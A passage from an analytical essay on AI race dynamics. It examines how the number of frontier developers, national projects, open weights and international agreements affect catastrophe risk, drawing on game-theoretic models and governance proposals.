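The risk is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The paper's general formula gives the same figures. For *n* teams with capabilities ranging from 0 to *µ*, the risk is *1 − µ/(e(n + 1))* as long as *µ* is no larger than *e*.

A team with no competitors would have no reason to skimp on safety. Adding a second team therefore raises the risk from zero to two-thirds, and the next three together add only another sixth. The world already has several frontier developers, so by this reasoning most of the added risk from competition is already present.

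### When extra teams add no risk

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. A team then cuts corners only if its capability is low, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than skimping on safety. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the paper's formula gives a risk of 56% for two teams and 72% for five. With *µ* = 5, the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

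If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is *1 − µ/(en)*, or zero when *µ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case. But by their formula, the risk stays at zero for up to five teams when *µ* = 5 and *e* = 1.

### Projects far behind the leaders

When capabilities are public, the risk for a given *e* depends only on the capability gap between the two leading teams. Suppose *e* = 1 and those teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, so the risk is 80%. A national project that enters at 0.3 doesn't change the risk, but one that enters at 0.85 cuts the gap to 0.05 and raises the risk to 95%.

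A close newcomer could be an ally. If its enmity towards the leader were only 0.1, the leader could beat it at any safety level up to *0.05/0.1 = 0.5*. The leader must already stay at or below 0.2 to beat the hostile team at 0.7, so the allied newcomer would not raise the risk. A European project close behind an American company might therefore be less dangerous than the same project in a hostile state.

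*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, which are the next closest. Most other national projects are further behind. EFAI, for example, has far too little computing power to challenge the leaders directly. On this view, such projects have almost no effect on the race between the leaders.

However, a project that has no chance of winning the race can still cause an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous system has an independent 5% chance of releasing it. The chance of at least one release is *1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%* with three developers and *1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%* with ten. A project that gains this ability two years late still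 raises the risk, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

### Luck, hostility and time

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability

*eᵐᵏ¹ / (eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²),*

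where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Take two equal states, one of which cuts its safety by 0.1. With *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52.5%, which is hardly worth the danger. With *m* = 50, it rises to 99.3%. A close race is therefore most dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests of its own. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each state's precautions burden only that state but benefit both. Several national projects that all test dangerous systems would have the same problem.

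The risk also depends on how hostile the laggard is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile laggard gambles on unsafe technology to get ahead, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the simpler model, by contrast, narrowing the gap always adds danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's finding has some support from an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

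A tie between developers does not have to end badly. In the simplest model, two equal teams choose only once and take no precautions, but real developers can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. It finds that tied firms may both pause without government intervention, but only if their systems are not too far beyond what safety research can handle.

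A critique in Lawfare argues that AI competition is not a race, because it has no finish line and rivals quickly copy any advance. If so, a developer gains less from cutting corners on safety than these models imply. But governments and companies that believe they are in a race may still behave as the models predict.

### How much the number of developers matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. They do so because the others are racing, and a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

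Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks when a company would accept a month's delay to make its AI safer. With *N* identical companies, each counts only *1/N* of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier. With Gan's figures, a company in a race of two accepts the delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. That threshold rises to 8.3 points with three companies and 10.6 with four.

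| Situation | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies under a common speed rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other figures depend on it, but comparing them is still informative. Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. An effective agreement therefore matters far more than a small change in the number of developers, and extra developers do the most harm if they prevent such an agreement.

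No such rule exists yet. In September 2026 six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

### More parties to verify

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most direct case that duplication harms coordination. A limit on AI development could now start with an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. If more countries had advanced projects, more governments would have to agree, and some might follow neither power. Each would also have to open its data centres, perhaps including military ones, to inspection.

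*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between the United States and China can last only while each side has time to respond if the other secretly advances. A third country outside the agreement also limits how long the pause can last, even if it is behind. A country 18 months behind that keeps up its pace would catch up about 18 months into the pause. The United States and China would have to persuade it to join before then or give up the pause.

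One reply is that other obstacles matter more than the number of governments. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Chatham House attributes the lack of global coordination to private control of data on what models can do, rivalry between states, and institutions without enforcement power. It expects meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. All three obstacles would remain even if every national project outside the United States and China closed.

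Large public projects may also be relatively easy to inspect. Barnett worries most about chips that nobody can locate because they were smuggled or sold to many small buyers, and recommends keeping chips in a few large data centres. A European gigafactory with a published address fits that advice quite well. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

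The objection applies mainly to limits on development. A limit can fail because one capable country stays out, but common tests and incident warnings are useful even if only some countries take part. A new member can usually make them more useful by contributing languages, staff or reports of its own accidents.

### Open weights

National projects often publish their models' weights, and a dangerous release cannot be undone. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a government ordered every copy deleted, it could not prove to other governments that none remained.

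Gan counters that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to weigh the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This argument requires complete and immediate publication, but real developers publish late and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published work to catch up.

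A simpler reply is that a lagging project's model adds little danger when stronger open-weight models, such as Chinese ones, are already available. This is convincing for now but may not remain so. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is roughly what EFAI could use for final training runs in a year. If today's best models are too dangerous to release openly, lagging national projects may soon face the same decision about whether to release their own.

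### National champions and weaker rules

A government that supports a domestic company may use international meetings to promote it. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, gives the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as an example. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety and common rules. In Paris, French officials put much of their effort into promoting Mistral and attracting investment, and President Macron promised investors he would "simplify" EU regulation. Frazier fears a cycle in which each country's defensive project reduces cooperation and gives other countries more reason to start their own.

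The summit is good evidence that a national champion can change a host's priorities, but not that the change is permanent. Mistral itself signed the Paris call on AI safety in November 2026.

The record on domestic rules is also mixed, since the EU and California both regulated frontier developers despite having companies to protect. Governments that owned a developer could face much stronger pressure to weaken such rules, because strict rules would reduce the value of their own investment.

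Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, however, that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago News, a government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer path to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. This is probably the strongest argument for adding a developer. But few governments have promised to go slowly, and most present their projects as a way to catch up. A public project under pressure to justify its cost might also behave much like a private one.

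### Why independence might help agreement

A state that accepts limits while depending on a foreign supplier has little protection if the supplier breaks its promises. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) develop this point in a model of two competing states. The leader shares some of its technology, and in return the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous kind. The bargain can hold without a court to enforce it, because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

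In this model, paying the laggard works less well than sharing knowledge with it. Once far enough ahead, the leader would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to compete. The bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect.

When the rewards for winning are high, Stafford and Trager find that two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A country far behind cannot credibly threaten to race, while one close behind may prefer to race. Building a redundant national system could therefore help a moderately strong competitor reach an agreement but do nothing for a weak one. A country that can resume racing can also cheat more easily, because it already has the skilled staff and computers.

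A government with its own AI system can also support strict rules without fearing how a supplier would react, but other governments have less power to make it comply. The effect on safety depends on what the government already wanted to do.

### Expertise, bargaining power and monopoly

Engineers who have trained a large model can judge other developers' claims better than officials who have only read about such models. A domestic project gives a government engineers with this experience. It may also give the government more influence in negotiations, as Galileo seems to have done for Europe. But Britain and Singapore built respected testing institutes without owning a leading model, so a government that wants expertise can get it from a testing institute, which costs far less than a frontier project.

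Bargaining power is also harder to obtain with AI than with satellite navigation. Galileo's signals could interfere with American ones, but a weak AI model does not interfere with a strong one. A weaker model gives its owner influence only if customers could switch to it or if it is close enough to the frontier to threaten the leader's position. Governments may also use any influence they gain for access or trade instead of safety.

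The argument about monopoly is the hardest to fit into the race models because most of them count only disasters and leave out the harm that a single developer, or the government controlling it, could do on purpose. A single developer therefore looks safest in those models. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the shutdown of Fable 5, Leicht (2026) imagines AI powerful enough to give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage. Countries without such a system would be at the mercy of those that had one.

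Armstrong and colleagues represent part of this fear as enmity. A state that expects a rival to abuse victory considers losing the race almost as bad as a disaster, so it accepts more risk to avoid losing. Building a competing system protects the state against abuse but may add to the race. A leader that shares the benefits and accepts outside supervision could reduce enmity without adding a developer, if others believe it will keep its promises. The June order made American promises of access harder to believe.

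### A joint project of middle powers

Smaller countries could pool their money in one project instead of each building its own. Leicht sets out what a serious attempt would take. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core, with places open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The cost would be about $500 billion over four years:

- $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them
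- $80 billion to keep voters and industries on side, for example through electricity subsidies
- $65 billion for staff
- about $65 billion for everything else, including buying existing AI companies and renting computers until the new ones are ready

Leicht's project would need more than 250 times as many chips as EFAI has.

The plan depends on the United States letting a rival project buy American chips. To get them, members would threaten to withhold supplies that American companies need, such as the European machines used to make advanced chips. The plan also depends on experienced researchers leaving American laboratories, with packages worth tens of millions of dollars each for senior staff, and on no member accepting a better offer from Washington and withdrawing. Leicht considers a cheaper version pointless because a lagging project could not copy the best American models if the United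 States restricted them, and importing them would cost less if it did not.

Leicht doubts that governments will ever pay for the project. Its effect on safety is also uncertain. Pooling would replace several weak national projects with one, leaving fewer parties to an agreement. But if the project succeeded, it would put another developer close to the leaders, where competition does the most harm in most models. The members would have to agree in advance on when to slow development, and Leicht's plan mainly covers how to accelerate it.

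Frazier suggests a less expensive alternative to national projects, in which countries would share AI technology by default and restrict it only for specific security reasons. Countries that accepted more transparency and inspection would get access to more advanced systems. This would reduce the need for duplication, but the leading countries would have to give up some control, and a later American government could withdraw.

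### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Governments could also let national developers continue under common supervision. Belfield (2024) borrows from the nuclear system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives most members access to that help in return for a promise not to build weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances probably explain part of this restraint.

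Under Belfield's plan, countries would first regulate their own large training runs. An international agency, growing out of the network of testing institutes, would then check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Countries that failed could not import the most advanced chips. Inspectors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, which inspectors could discover without seeing the work.

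Belfield also proposes a joint frontier project between the United States and its allies that would gradually absorb their separate efforts. The project would reduce the number of competitors and give allies a share in the result. However, it depends on allies trusting American leadership and on American companies giving up some of the most valuable work in their industry.

Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of computing power. Belfield expected that almost no company would be able to train frontier models, and thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the plan's extra scrutiny would begin. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to supervise many more developers. Belfield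 acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

Chip supply must also stay concentrated. Many steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This makes a ban on exports to uncooperative countries unusually powerful. But the agency would have little leverage over a country that made its own advanced chips, as China is already trying to do.
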